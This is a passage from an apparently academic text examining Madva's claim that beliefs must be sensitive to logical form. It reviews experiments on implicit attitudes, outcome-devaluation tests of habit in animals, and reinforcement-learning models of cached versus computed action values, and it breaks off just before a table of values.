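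The first condition is weak on its own, because any difference in response satisfies it. A state that reacted only to the word "not" would distinguish "John is a mason" from "John is not a mason". But it would treat "John is a mason, not a plumber" as a denial that he is a mason, and miss the denial in "It is false that John is a mason". Rewording a thought without changing its logical form would expose these errors, so a good test needs both kinds of comparison, whether the subject is a person or a language model.

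Both conditions assume that the thoughts are simple, the concepts are familiar and the person is not exhausted or drugged. Even so, the second may look too strict. "To the victor go the spoils" is more memorable than "The spoils go to the victor", and either phrase might put Theo in a bad mood by reminding him of political cronyism. Madva replies that Theo would still draw much the same conclusion about who should get the pot in a poker game. "Similar" therefore has to mean similar in the conclusions and replies the thought leads to, not in every effect it has. This restriction is reasonable, but if two wordings lead to different reactions, an experimenter must decide whether the person failed to follow the thought or followed it and also reacted to the wording.

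She must also decide which sentences share a logical form. Madva takes no position on what logical form is. Some philosophers think of it as a sentence's hidden structure. Others say only that some sentences have the same form, as "Snow is white" and its German translation do, without treating the form as a further thing they share. He notes that someone might count the order of the parts as belonging to the form, so that "If A, B" would differ in form from "B, if A". He thinks this would be confusing, and in simple cases few people would disagree.

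### How the three markers are ordered

Madva argues that form-sensitivity is the most basic of the three markers because all inference and most evidence-sensitivity depend on it. A state cannot take part in an inference, even occasionally, unless it responds to the form of the thoughts it combines with. The meaning of much evidence also depends on its form. For example, the report that the glass has cracked and the report that it has not use almost the same words but have opposite meanings. A state that missed the difference could still respond to a narrow kind of evidence, which is which things the person has seen, heard or thought of together.

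A state can be sensitive to logical form without being responsive to evidence, as stubborn convictions show. A person with such a conviction may find fault with contrary evidence, reject some other belief, or look for a way to reconcile the evidence with her conviction, and each of these responses requires her to see what the evidence implies. On Madva's test, Arpaly's Solomon, who still thinks that women cannot reason abstractly after a year among women who do, has an ordinary belief that he holds irrationally. Solomon was a difficult case for Levy's boundary between beliefs and patchy endorsements because he was so unresponsive to evidence. Madva's test avoids that difficulty because it depends on whether Solomon can follow an argument against his view, even if only to dispute it.

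The claim about inference depends on what counts as an inference. Patronnikov's 2025 doctoral thesis, *The representational structure of implicit attitudes*, distinguishes two approaches. One defines inference by the psychological structure behind a transition between mental states. The other defines it in epistemic terms and leaves the underlying process open. Patronnikov argues that one account of the second kind, Susanna Siegel's, allows states with a merely associative structure to take part in inferences. If so, some inferences might not need form-sensitivity. But Patronnikov defends the view that automatic attitudes are beliefs, and concludes that anyone who argues for this view from the attitudes' role in inference needs the first approach. The people Madva is arguing against therefore have their own reason to accept the narrower, psychological sense of "inference", in which his ordering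 is most plausible.

Form-sensitivity is not sufficient for belief. Madva says that it can also show up in daydreams and hypothetical reasoning. Someone may suppose that John is a mason, combine this with the thought that masons know how to mix mortar, and conclude that on this supposition John can mix mortar, without believing that he is a mason. So the test admits some of the same imaginings that Madva faulted the loosest test for admitting. Stich's stored rule of grammar might pass too, at least within its narrow domain, since it has to distinguish sentences by their structure. Failing the test would count against a state's being a belief, but a state that passes may still be something else. Madva suggests that evidence-sensitivity and inferential promiscuity may together be enough for belief even if neither is necessary.

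### Sensitivity, structure and maps

It is easy to confuse responding to logical form with having a sentence-like structure. Stammers (2017), in *A Patchier Picture Still*, uses Dan and George to explain the difference between a proposition and an association. The proposition that Dan loves George states a relation between them. If we add that Dan has bought a present for the only person he loves, we can conclude that he has bought one for George. An association between the two men reflects only how far someone has experienced them together, and the information about the present adds nothing to it.

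Mandelbaum therefore infers structure from behaviour. If telling someone a fact just once changes an automatic attitude, he takes this as evidence that the attitude has a propositional structure, and Stammers agrees. Madva considers this inference contentious. Some philosophers who identify belief with a set of dispositions, and deny that all beliefs share an internal structure, can still accept that a believer will respond differently to the claim that old people are bad drivers and to its denial. Inferring belief from propositional structure is also doubtful, since *Neither fish nor fowl* attributes such structure to automatic attitudes and yet finds them too unresponsive to be beliefs.

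Madva's conditions concern what a state responds to, so maps and mental images could meet them despite containing nothing like "not" or "if". He leaves open whether automatic attitudes are like maps. A requirement that beliefs resemble sentences would rule out Maya's image of Brussels, but that image can still be sensitive to logical form. Suppose Maya hears that a museum is north of the canal and adds it there. If she then learns that it is not north of the canal, she can remove it. If someone tells her that the canal is north of the museum, she can put the museum on the southern side. Her image has responded correctly to a denial and to a change in which thing is north of which.

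"Or" is more difficult. If Maya hears that the museum is either north or south of the canal, she has no single place to put it on an ordinary map. She could keep two versions of the image, or she could leave the museum off and remember the sentence. If she leaves it off, the image is the same as if she had heard nothing, so it would be more natural to say that her belief about the museum isn't part of the image.

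An argument can change a state indirectly, without that state being sensitive to logical form. Madva imagines an argument that persuades someone to stand up, which lowers a measure of her blood pressure. The change occurs only because she understood the argument and stood up, and nobody would call blood pressure sensitive to logical form. Similarly, a well-argued case for liking Bob might produce pleasant feelings, which might then become associated with Bob's face. A researcher could test this explanation by separating the feelings from the argument, for instance by giving people good news about Bob while they were in a bad mood. Without such a test, the explanation would be too convenient, because a defender could attribute any success to a hidden intermediate step.

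### Animals, infants and partial failure

Madva's examples are in English, but he says logical form need not involve language, so the test could still apply to animals and infants. Almost any creature would benefit from distinguishing a signal that pain is about to begin from a signal that it is about to end, and from preferring the second. Philosophers who discuss animal minds, such as José Luis Bermúdez, also ask whether animals make "proto-inferences", simple versions of reasoning that need no words. For example, an animal that knows there is food in one of two boxes might find the first one empty and go straight to the second.

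These examples show how an animal could pass, but they don't show that any animal does. An animal might tell the two pain signals apart using two separately learned associations, and it might go to the second box because it avoids empty ones. Madva notes that researchers look for evidence of what the animal would have done in other circumstances. The evidence would be more convincing if the animal responded correctly the first time it met a new combination of familiar signals, before it could have learned an association for that combination. Form-sensitivity is still an easier condition for animals to meet than Gendler's, because it does not require them to revise a belief whenever their total evidence changes.

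The conditions also do not specify how many logical words a state must respond to. Madva lists many contrasts that nobody had tested on automatic attitudes, including "and" versus "or", "some" versus "all", past versus future, and required versus permitted. If automatic attitudes respond only to which words and images occur together, "Bob is a mailman or a murderer" should make almost as bad an impression as "Bob is a mailman and a murderer".

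Suppose a state handled "not" correctly but treated "or" like "and". It would fail a strict reading of different-different, because it would respond in the same way to two thoughts with different forms. But Madva says that a mixed pattern like this would place automatic attitudes between belief and non-belief, and would show where in between they lie. This is hard to reconcile with a necessary condition, which a state either meets or does not. The strict reading also risks excluding ordinary beliefs. Many people who are told that if it rained, the road is wet, then see a wet road and conclude that it rained. Most would notice the mistake if it were pointed out, which makes it like Madeleine's slip. But a person who never saw the mistake would still have beliefs about the rain.

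A more defensible version would count a state as a belief only if it is sensitive to the simplest contrasts, such as asserting versus denying, or who did what to whom. Above that minimum, form-sensitivity would be a matter of degree, like the other two markers. The degrees would also be easier to describe. Finding that an attitude responds to information about causes but not to negation is more useful than calling it "patchy".

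### Replies to Madva

Mandelbaum objected to the argument in the comments on Brains Blog's *Symposium on Del Pinal and Spaulding, “Conceptual Centrality and Implicit Bias”*. He said that if it worked, it would show that nobody has any beliefs, since every belief sometimes fails to function as it should. Contrary evidence may even strengthen strongly held beliefs. If someone gives you evidence that you are a morally bad person, you are unlikely to change your mind just because of its logical form. Madva replied that he had framed the condition to allow for such deviance and for lapses in performance. Madva seems right about the example. Like Madeleine defending Mason, a person who resists evidence that she is morally bad does so because she sees what the evidence implies.

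Mandelbaum's other point is harder to answer. He thinks what matters is whether a state can change on the basis of logical form alone, and that occasional failures do not show that it can't. If he is right, one clear success would show that a state has this ability, while failures would count against it only if nothing else could explain them. Inattention can explain Madeleine's slip, since she corrects it when she pays attention. But automatic attitudes usually operate without much attention. If a person's automatic response improves only after she thinks carefully, her considered beliefs may have taken over, and it would be hard to credit the improvement to the automatic attitude.

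Karlan, who thinks that automatic attitudes are beliefs, explains their failures differently. He argues that such beliefs can resist evidence because of irrational or arational transitions between them and other mental states, where an arational transition is merely causal and reasons play no part in it. The Madeleine who cannot be corrected might then have a normal belief that John is not a mason, and the fault might lie in the step from that belief to her question. The story doesn't rule this out. Madva concludes only that at least one of the states involved is not form-sensitive, and even this assumes that the fault lies in a state and not in a transition. But Karlan still holds that beliefs must be able to respond to evidence, and he asks how a state without that capacity could be rational or irrational. He therefore still needs cases in which automatic attitudes respond as beliefs would.

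In the same online discussion, Spaulding doubted that experiments in which people say "no" to a stereotype or "yes" to its opposite tell us much about the logical form of what they have in mind. Mandelbaum agreed. Madva's claim is about what an attitude responds to, not the attitude's own form, but the doubt still applies to it. Someone who presses "no" might be thinking that the stereotype is false, that she disapproves of it, or only that the instructions tell her to reject it. Unless the experimenter knows which of these it is, she cannot say which logical forms she has compared. Madva had raised the same worry in his paper, and reminded the others that he had called the existing evidence inconclusive.

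Stammers rejects the sharp division that Madva hopes to find. She places all attitudes on one continuum according to how widely they respond to content, with some ordinary beliefs below some automatic attitudes. Madva claims that automatic attitudes, as a class, do not respond to logical form at all. A single automatic attitude would refute that claim if it clearly responded to form and no feeling or other intermediate step explained the result. It would not refute the proposal that beliefs must be form-sensitive, because the attitude might be a belief.

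## Experiments on people: do automatic attitudes follow logic and evidence?

Madva predicts that people's automatic attitudes will stay the same if researchers change only the logical form of what people see or hear. To test this, researchers need to measure attitudes without relying on what people say about themselves. They have several ways to do this, but none is very reliable.

### Measuring an attitude without asking

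In one version of the Implicit Association Test, people press one key for pictures of old people and pleasant words such as "fantastic", and another key for pictures of young people and unpleasant words such as "pain". Then the rule changes, and old faces share a key with the unpleasant words. Someone who sorts faster and more accurately under the second rule counts as having an automatic bias against the old. In affective priming, a picture appears just before a word, and the person must ignore the picture and classify the word as positive or negative. If a certain kind of picture makes her quicker to classify negative words, she probably has a negative reaction to it. Kurdi (2022) lists a third common task, the Affect Misattribution Procedure, in which people glimpse a picture and then judge whether an unfamiliar symbol is pleasant. Their reaction to the picture tends to influence the judgement.

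Spaulding reports in *Beliefs and Biases* that people's scores on such tests often change when they take the same test again. A person might show a moderate bias against old people the first time, then a strong one, then a slight one. Scores on different tests that supposedly measure the same bias also correlate only weakly or moderately. Edouard Machery concludes that the tests do not measure a single stable attitude.

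This unreliability is a serious problem for anyone who wants to tell one person what her biases are. It matters less in an experiment that randomly assigns people to two groups, because chance fluctuations mostly cancel out in the groups' averages. Such an experiment can therefore still show that one kind of information affects automatic evaluations and another does not. However, it needs many participants, and a result from one task may not carry over to another.

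### Sugar, stereotypes and aliens

The psychologist Paul Rozin got an early result about negation without a speeded task. In 1986, he and his colleagues had people watch sugar go into two bottles and then label one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide". The participants knew that both bottles held sugar, but they were less willing to drink from the one labeled "sodium cyanide". In a 1990 follow-up, that label truthfully said "not sodium cyanide", and people were still reluctant.

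The word "cyanide" seems to have produced the reaction despite the "not". But people usually write "not poison" on a container only if they have a reason, so a label like this might unsettle someone who understood it perfectly. The participants knew nobody had such a reason here, but in the first experiment they had also known there was no cyanide, and that had not reassured them.

Madva examines two later experiments on saying no to racial stereotypes. Kerry Kawakami and colleagues (2000) showed people photographs of black and white men, each paired with a word. One group pressed "NO" when the pairing fitted a stereotype, such as a black face with "athletic", and "YES" when it went against one, such as a white face with "athletic". After hundreds of trials, this group showed no bias on one measure. People who had given the opposite answers were still biased, as were people with no training.

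Those who lost their bias had both denied stereotypes and affirmed their opposites. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2008) assigned these tasks to separate groups, who all saw the same faces and words. Affirming the opposites reduced automatic bias, but denying the stereotypes increased it. The earlier success may therefore have come entirely from the "YES" responses.

Even so, the second experiment tests only indirectly whether automatic attitudes are sensitive to "not", because the two groups differed both in whether they said yes or no and in which pairings they responded to. A direct test would have some people affirm a set of pairings and others deny the same set. Madva's view makes a risky prediction about one of the missing groups, people who repeatedly deny that white men are athletic. If automatic attitudes respond only to what people attend to together, these denials should reduce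 bias about as well as affirming the same pairing does. A group that affirmed stereotypes would be less informative, because many adults are already so biased that their bias has little room to increase.

Tal Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan (2013) avoided some of these problems by using imaginary creatures about which nobody had an opinion. In two studies, participants learned about four kinds of alien. One appeared just before a pleasant melody began and another just before the melody ended. The other two did the same with a horrifying scream. Participants said they liked the aliens in the way one would expect from what the aliens did, but the implicit measure gave a different result:

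| What the alien signals | Stated attitude | Implicit attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Melody begins | Favourable | Favourable |
| Melody ends | Unfavourable | Favourable |
| Scream begins | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |
| Scream ends | Favourable | Unfavourable |

(The entries are relative, since the measures compared the aliens with one another.) The participants had evidently worked out which alien ended the scream, because otherwise they would have had no reason to say they liked it. Yet their automatic evaluations did not reflect this knowledge. The learning phase contained only pictures and sounds, so difficulty understanding a sentence cannot explain the failure. Madva adds that Gawronski and colleagues found the same pattern for drugs that caused or prevented good and bad outcomes. People said they liked a drug that prevented something bad, but their implicit evaluations of it were negative.

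Robert Rydell and colleagues (2006) ran the experiment behind Madva's story of Madeleine and Bob, and found the same split between what people said and their implicit scores. This result has not held up well. When Tobias Heycke and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018, the implicit scores followed the written descriptions of Bob and not the flashed words. More recent work also casts doubt on learning from pairings of which people are unaware. In four preregistered experiments with 502 people, researchers corrected a bias in the usual test of awareness and still found no evidence for it. (To preregister an experiment is to publish the plan before collecting the data.)

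Implicit and explicit evaluations may still differ when people can see everything they are shown. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reports eight experiments, with 6,794 people, in which researchers induced new evaluations using a procedure designed to shift the implicit and explicit ones in opposite directions. Madva's argument therefore doesn't need the results with subliminal words, and the results with the aliens support it better.

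### Two wordings of the same plan

There is much less evidence on Madva's other condition, that a state should respond similarly to the same thought in different words. In his main example, people must press "shoot" if a man on the screen holds a gun and "don't shoot" if he holds a phone. Many participants are quicker and more likely to shoot unarmed black men than unarmed white men.

Saaid Mendoza and colleagues (2010) had some participants rehearse the plan "I will always shoot a person I see with a gun" and others rehearse "If I see a person with a gun, then I will shoot." The first group did no better than people with no plan, while the second group was significantly more accurate. Madva suspects that word order made the difference. In the second plan, as in the task, the gun comes before the shooting. An experiment by Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2008) fits this. People who had made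 an if-then plan recognised words for the planned action faster after seeing a word for the cue, but the action words did not help them recognise the cue words, whereas a simple association, such as the one between salt and pepper, ought to work in both directions.

Madva admits that the two plans are not perfect paraphrases and that the first may be harder to take in. He suggests comparing the second plan with "I will shoot, if I see a person with a gun", or with if-then plans in awkward English. But even a clear difference between perfect paraphrases would be hard to interpret. A recipe is easier to follow if it gives the steps in the order the cook needs them, but struggling with a badly ordered recipe doesn't show that the cook failed to understand it. The shooter experiment shows how people use a plan under time pressure, which is quite different from showing what their attitudes respond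 to.

### When the relation changes the attitude

Several experiments suggest that automatic attitudes do follow logic and evidence. In a study that Madva discusses, Riccardo Zanon and colleagues (2014) told people that an unfamiliar word had the opposite meaning to the familiar word shown with it. People who saw the new word with "happy" then showed a dislike of it on an implicit measure. In a second study, telling people that two things would occur together had the same effect as repeatedly showing them the pairings.

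If only the pairing mattered, a word that kept appearing with "happy" should have become more pleasant. Madva points out that people in the alien experiments also had the information they needed to override the pairing, but their implicit evaluations still followed it. Zanon's participants were given a rule at the start, while those in the alien experiments had to learn the relation from the timing of sounds. That difference could explain why the results conflict, but Zanon's result would still contradict the claim that automatic attitudes never respond to relations.

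Researchers have also compared relations that are not opposites. In one experiment, people read either that Bob causes positive outcomes or that Bob predicts them. Both sentences put Bob's name next to the same pleasant words, but the verb affected implicit as well as explicit evaluations.

An experiment on logical inference in Kurdi and Dunham (2021), *Sensitivity of implicit evaluations to accurate and erroneous propositional inferences*, further challenges Madva's view. Almost 4,000 people read conditional statements about invented characters, such as "if you see a blue square, Ibbonif is sincere", and then saw either a blue square or something else. When the square appeared, they could validly conclude that Ibbonif was sincere. When it did not appear, nothing followed about him, but some people wrongly concluded that he was not sincere. Implicit evaluations followed the conclusions people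 drew, including the mistaken ones.

The mistakes are especially hard to explain if implicit attitudes simply record which words occurred together. Ibbonif's name appeared with "sincere" whether or not the square turned up, so the pairing alone should have made people like him more. To end up with a lower opinion of him, a person had to take the "if" into account and then reason badly with it.

### First impressions that reverse at once

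Experiments on first impressions test whether automatic attitudes respond to evidence as well as to single words. An earlier study by Rydell suggested that they respond slowly. People read statements such as "Bob continually yells at his wife in public". What they said about Bob changed after about 20 statements, but their automatic attitudes took about 100 to change, which looks like the gradual growth of a habit.

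Jeremy Cone and Melissa Ferguson (2015) found that a single fact can reverse an automatic attitude. Participants learned many good things about a man, then learned that he had done something appalling. Their automatic evaluations of him immediately became negative. A pure counting process would have given one bad item little weight against so many good ones.

Thomas Mann and Ferguson (2015) produced a reversal in the other direction. Participants formed a bad impression of a man after reading that he had broken into his neighbours' houses. When they learned that the houses had been on fire and that he had gone in to rescue children, their implicit evaluations became positive. An unrelated act of heroism, which did not change the meaning of the break-ins, did much less to repair the impression. The participants had no time to practise, so this result is easier to interpret than the walkway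 example in Chapter 2, where jumping on the glass might supply evidence or only practice.

Information about oppression is another case in which word associations conflict with the message. Reading that a group suffered atrocities puts its name among many negative words, yet Kurdi et al. (2023) found that such information tends to make implicit evaluations of the group more positive, even if the group is well known or the participants' own. The effect also depended on how aware the public was of the history. To react this way, people need to distinguish those who committed the atrocities from those who suffered them.

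Studies of persuasive argument are harder to interpret. Pablo Briñol and colleagues (2009) gave people strong or weak arguments for hiring more African-American professors. Among those encouraged to think carefully, the strong arguments left less automatic bias than the weak ones. A follow-up asked people to list their thoughts, and the effect depended on how far favourable thoughts outnumbered unfavourable ones. The researchers inferred that each favourable thought gave people practice in evaluating black people positively, and that this practice changed their scores for automatic bias. On that account, a person needs to understand the argument to have the thoughts, but the practice could then change the automatic attitude even if that attitude isn't sensitive to logic.

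### Which wins when pairing and meaning conflict?

A 2023 meta-analysis combined 660 results from 51 reports, with 23,255 adult participants, to compare the effects of stated relations with those of mere pairings. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. When the relation and the pairing conflicted, evaluations followed the stated relation on average. The effect was large for self-reported evaluations (g = 0.97) and smaller for implicit evaluations (g = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.35). If implicit evaluations followed pairings alone, their g should have been negative.

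However, the results varied widely. The researchers estimated that the effect on implicit evaluations in a new study of this kind could fall anywhere between −0.46 and 1.00. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a little under a quarter of new studies would have a true effect below zero, meaning that the pairing would have the stronger influence. So the result with the aliens and the opposite results in other experiments need not be flukes.

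Relations seem to have less effect on implicit evaluations than on self-reported ones, and the unreliability of the implicit tests is not enough to explain the difference. Random error spreads scores out, which reduces g in proportion to the square root of the test's reliability. If both kinds of evaluation really changed equally and the self-reports contained no error, the implicit tests would need a reliability of about 0.08, where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect, for unreliability alone to reduce g from 0.97 to 0.27. The tests' reliability is low, but it is higher than that.

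An average of this kind also conceals how much the pairing contributes, since it gives only the net result of two opposing influences. Researchers have tried to separate them with models of individual responses. Suppose that people quickly classify new products as good or bad after learning what each one causes or prevents. In one model of this sort, R is the probability that a response follows what the product does. If it does not, C is the probability that it follows the pleasantness of whatever appeared with the product. If neither happens, the person answers "good" with probability B. This gives four predictions:

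- Causes something good: P("good") = R + (1 − R)C + (1 − R)(1 − C)B
- Prevents something good: P("good") = (1 − R)C + (1 − R)(1 − C)B
- Causes something bad: P("good") = (1 − R)(1 − C)B
- Prevents something bad: P("good") = R + (1 − R)(1 − C)B

Subtracting the second line from the first gives R, and subtracting the third from the second gives (1 − R)C. For example, if people called the four kinds of product good 72%, 42%, 28% and 58% of the time, R would be 0.3 and C would be 0.2. Madva's hypothesis requires R to be zero for automatic responses, whereas C would be zero if only meaning mattered.

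*Are there two independent evaluative conditioning effects in relational paradigms?* reports four experiments that developed and checked a model of this type, because average scores could not be used to determine whether pairings and their meaning have separate effects. But a C above zero would not prove that there are two mechanisms. Someone might learn that a sunscreen prevents cancer and later remember only that it had something to do with cancer. Her response would then follow the pairing, even though she had stored an ordinary belief and forgotten part of it.

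Whatever the mechanism, the pairing seems to affect how people evaluate things. *The assimilative effect of co-occurrence on evaluation* uses the example of Batman, who is always around crime because he fights it. Being around crime might make people like him a little less than they would based on his crime-fighting alone. *An Assimilative Effect of Stimulus Co-Occurrence on Evaluation Despite Contrasting Relational Information* (2023) concludes that such effects may be ubiquitous, occurring even when the stated relation implies the opposite evaluation.

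Pairings also affect the feelings people report, not just their automatic responses. In the four experiments of *Does Co-Occurrence Information Influence Evaluations Beyond Relational Meaning?*, people reported more mixed feelings about things when the pairing suggested one evaluation and the relation suggested another. The researchers also tracked how people moved a computer mouse towards their answer, which can reveal hesitation. The movements showed more ambivalence when people had experienced the pairings, but not when they had only read about them. If pairings affect reported feelings too, sensitivity to pairings cannot distinguish implicit attitudes from beliefs. The distinction would have to depend on whether a state responds to anything else.

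### What the tasks leave open

Madva warns that no implicit measure isolates a single process. A lower score may mean that the attitude has changed or that the person has got better at controlling its effects, and mentally tired people show more bias than alert ones. Statistical models can partly separate attitude from control. When researchers applied these models to training against stereotypes and to if-then plans, they found that both attitude and control had changed. Madva objected in 2015 that the experiments cited in support of the belief view had not used such models or retested people after even a short delay.

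There is good reason to measure implicit attitudes after a delay, because they can change temporarily without a change in belief. Smokers who have gone without nicotine have positive implicit attitudes to smoking, but just after a cigarette their attitudes are slightly more negative than those of non-smokers. The cigarette is unlikely to have given them new beliefs about smoking. In another study, a persuasive message changed people's scores on one implicit measure but not on a second that they completed immediately afterwards. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants and found that changes were often weak, with standardised effects below 0.3. Most of the studies had looked only at the short-term effects of a single session. *The robustness of implicit evaluation updating* also reports that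 there are few demonstrations of long-term change, especially from negative to positive.

Automatic attitudes can change lastingly, though Madva's clearest example involves training rather than argument. Patients recovering from alcoholism spent four 15-minute sessions repeatedly making avoidance responses to pictures of alcohol, then had three months of standard therapy. They were less likely to have relapsed at least a year after leaving the clinic. A second trial repeated the result and found that the training had worked partly by making implicit attitudes to alcohol more negative. Therapy without the training had no effect on those attitudes. This shows that months of talking can leave an automatic attitude unchanged, but it doesn't tell us whether such attitudes can respond to logical form.

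Most of the evidence for sensitivity concerns Ibbonif, Bob and other targets that people had met a few minutes earlier, whereas Juliet has had her bias for years. A state might be sensitive to "not" and "if" while it is forming and later become hard to shift, as often happens with ordinary opinions. The results on oppression matter partly because they concern groups people already knew. But they show attitudes becoming more positive, which doesn't establish that an argument can undo a lifelong prejudice.

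Researchers have tested "if", but they have hardly tested most of the other logical words on Madva's list, including "or". Even with "not", researchers can easily expect too much of people. The Association of American Universities (AAU) describes an experiment on ordinary reading in which people moved a cursor to show what a phrase meant. They first treated "not hot" as closer to "hot" and only later settled on something between hot and cold. A quick task may therefore measure people's responses before they have finished understanding the sentence. A partial effect of "not" may also be correct, because a man who is not cruel need not be kind.

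### Does total insensitivity survive?

It is no longer plausible that scores on implicit measures are totally insensitive to logic and evidence. On average, being told how two things are related affects the scores more than a conflicting pairing does, and people's implicit evaluations can follow an inference even when it is mistaken. Pairings still matter, sometimes more than anything else. The results look more like Levy's patchy endorsements, or the mixed pattern that Madva said would place implicit attitudes between belief and non-belief, than like the sharp division Madva expected.

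Madva could still defend his claim about the attitudes behind the scores with his earlier suggestion that information changes those attitudes only through the feelings it produces. The reversal of first impressions could work this way, since learning about the fire would make people feel warmly towards the man who went in. The results for Ibbonif could too, if people warmed to him after concluding that he was sincere. Forscher and colleagues found that putting people in particular moods was among the least effective ways of changing implicit scores. This counts a little against the idea, though a general mood is not the same as a feeling about one person.

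Nearly all these experiments, however, measure liking, and anything that makes someone more likeable also tends to produce a pleasant feeling about him. A fairer test would use facts that people have no feelings about. Researchers could tell participants that if the light is green, Ibbonif lives in the north, and then see whether a speeded task links him with north or south. If the automatic response followed the inference, and still did so a week later, it would be very hard to explain the result by feelings.

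## Experiments on habit in animals, people and trained agents

The experiments on implicit attitudes mostly measured what people like, but the conflict cases are about what people do. Ben, for example, keeps driving to the closed bridge even though the trip no longer gets him anything he wants. Psychologists who study learning have a standard test for this sort of persistence. It requires no speech, so they can use it on rats as well as people.

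### The devaluation test

The outcome-devaluation test has three stages. The experimenter first trains an animal to do something for a reward, usually to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, she makes the food unwanted, either by letting the animal eat until it is full or by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, she returns the animal to the lever and counts its presses without giving it any food.

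The experimenter withholds the food during the test so that the rat cannot learn anything new about it. If pellets still arrived, the rat could discover that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and it would slow down even if it had never known what the lever produced. Without pellets, slowing down requires the rat to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets made it ill. If it keeps pressing even though it would refuse to eat the pellets, it is pressing out of habit.

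A rat might also slow down because illness has put it off food in general, or because pressing no longer produces food. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ruled out both explanations. Their hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind regardless of what they did. Some rats then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and the others to the free food. All the rats were now averse to one of the foods, and none received food during the test, but those averse to the earned food pressed less. This happened both when the foods were presented on separate days and, in a second experiment, when they alternated within each session. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

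Longer training can change the result. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) write in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that rats usually work less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing for it after extensive training. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports the first half of this pattern in mice. After limited training, the mice pressed less when they had filled up on the flavour they had earned than when they had filled up on a different one.

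Habit formation depends on more than the number of repetitions. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit if the lever works throughout a long session. But when rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone, they still responded to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. About half of these tones brought no food. When Bouton's group arranged for every tone to bring food, the rats did develop a habit. He suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. This explanation may be incomplete, because habits developed even with unpredictable rewards when the signal was the lever sliding into the box.

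Bouton also reports that habits can be reversed. A change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make a rat's lever pressing depend on its goal again, so the habit seems to have suppressed the animal's knowledge of what the lever produces without erasing it.

### Does the animal believe and want anything?

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990 that experiments like these could show whether an animal acts on beliefs and desires. They restate the proposal in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995). On their proposal, beliefs and desires should be used to explain an action only if there is experimental evidence that the action results from rationally combining a belief about its outcome with a desire for that outcome. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these two requirements the belief criterion and the desire criterion.

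Devaluation changes the desire. To test the belief, an experimenter changes the link between the action and the reward. She can give food equally often whether or not the animal presses, or use an omission schedule, in which pressing cancels food that would otherwise have come. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) describe omission schedules in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. An animal that presses because it believes pressing brings food should stop.

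Heyes and Dickinson show the record of one pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and so pecked at the signal. The pigeon was then put on an omission schedule, in which pecking cancelled the food. The signal stopped predicting food, and the bird gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles can continue indefinitely.

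Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that an animal might keep responding because it still reasonably believes that the response works. In one such experiment, chicks that kept running towards a food bowl still got food about 30% of the time, which might sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the pigeon's cycle rules this out, because the bird resumes pecking after trials in which it got food by not pecking. Those trials are evidence against the belief that pecking brings food. The reply is convincing about that belief, but the bird may still have accurate information about the signal, since its pecking rises and falls with what the signal predicts.

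Allen and Bekoff also argued that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because researchers can always revise a background assumption instead. Heyes and Dickinson agree and give an example. Making rats thirsty instead of hungry changes how hard they work for sugar water only if they have previously tasted both the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this could easily conclude that the rats were acting without a goal, when in fact they had not yet learned how good the drink was when they were thirsty.

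The remaining disagreement is about animals outside the laboratory. Allen and Bekoff thought that the tests neglected animals' evolutionary history, and that a state such as a bee's map of its surroundings might have content even if the behaviour it caused failed the tests. Heyes and Dickinson replied that evolution makes even mindless behaviour look sensible in an animal's normal environment, so experimenters have to create situations in which the usual connections no longer hold. This is a good reason not to attribute beliefs to an animal until it passes, but a weaker reason to conclude that an animal that fails has none, since it may have failed because of the experimenter's choice of task.

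Even a rat that passes might fail Stich's requirement of inferential promiscuity, that beliefs combine freely with one another. The rat has combined information about the lever with information about the pellets, but it may not be able to use either for anything else. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues that animals can have reasons for acting that are tied to particular contexts, which she calls "islands of practical rationality". On her view, a reason can belong to the animal itself without inferential promiscuity, although the animal must be able to make mistakes.

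Devaluation tests whether an action depends on what the agent expects from it and currently wants, which the three markers do not test. The procedure does not contradict the rat's information that pressing produces pellets. A person could likewise have a belief that has all three markers while a habit controls what she does. Ben's belief that the bridge is closed may be fully responsive to evidence and still not influence his driving that morning.

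### Cached and computed values

The theory of reinforcement learning, which is about learning from reward, gives a precise account of the difference. An agent can store a single number, Q, for how well an action has paid in the past. After each attempt, it updates the number:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Q rises if the reward is greater than Q and falls if it is smaller. Suppose that nine presses in ten bring a pellet and that a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat. After many presses, Q will settle at around 0.9. This cached value records how much reward pressing has brought on average, but not that the reward was pellets.

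An agent can also work out the value of an action when it needs it, from what it expects to happen and how much it wants each outcome:

Value of action = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

P is the probability of an outcome given the action, U is the outcome's current worth, and Σ means summing over all the outcomes. For the hungry rat, this gives 0.9 × 1 for a pellet plus 0.1 × 0 for no pellet, which is also 0.9. So before devaluation, the two methods lead to the same behaviour.

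Now suppose the rat falls ill after eating pellets in its home cage, and a pellet's worth drops to 0. The computed value becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0 before the rat touches the lever again. The cached value is still 0.9, because the rule updates it only after a press. With a learning rate of 0.1, the values during the test are:

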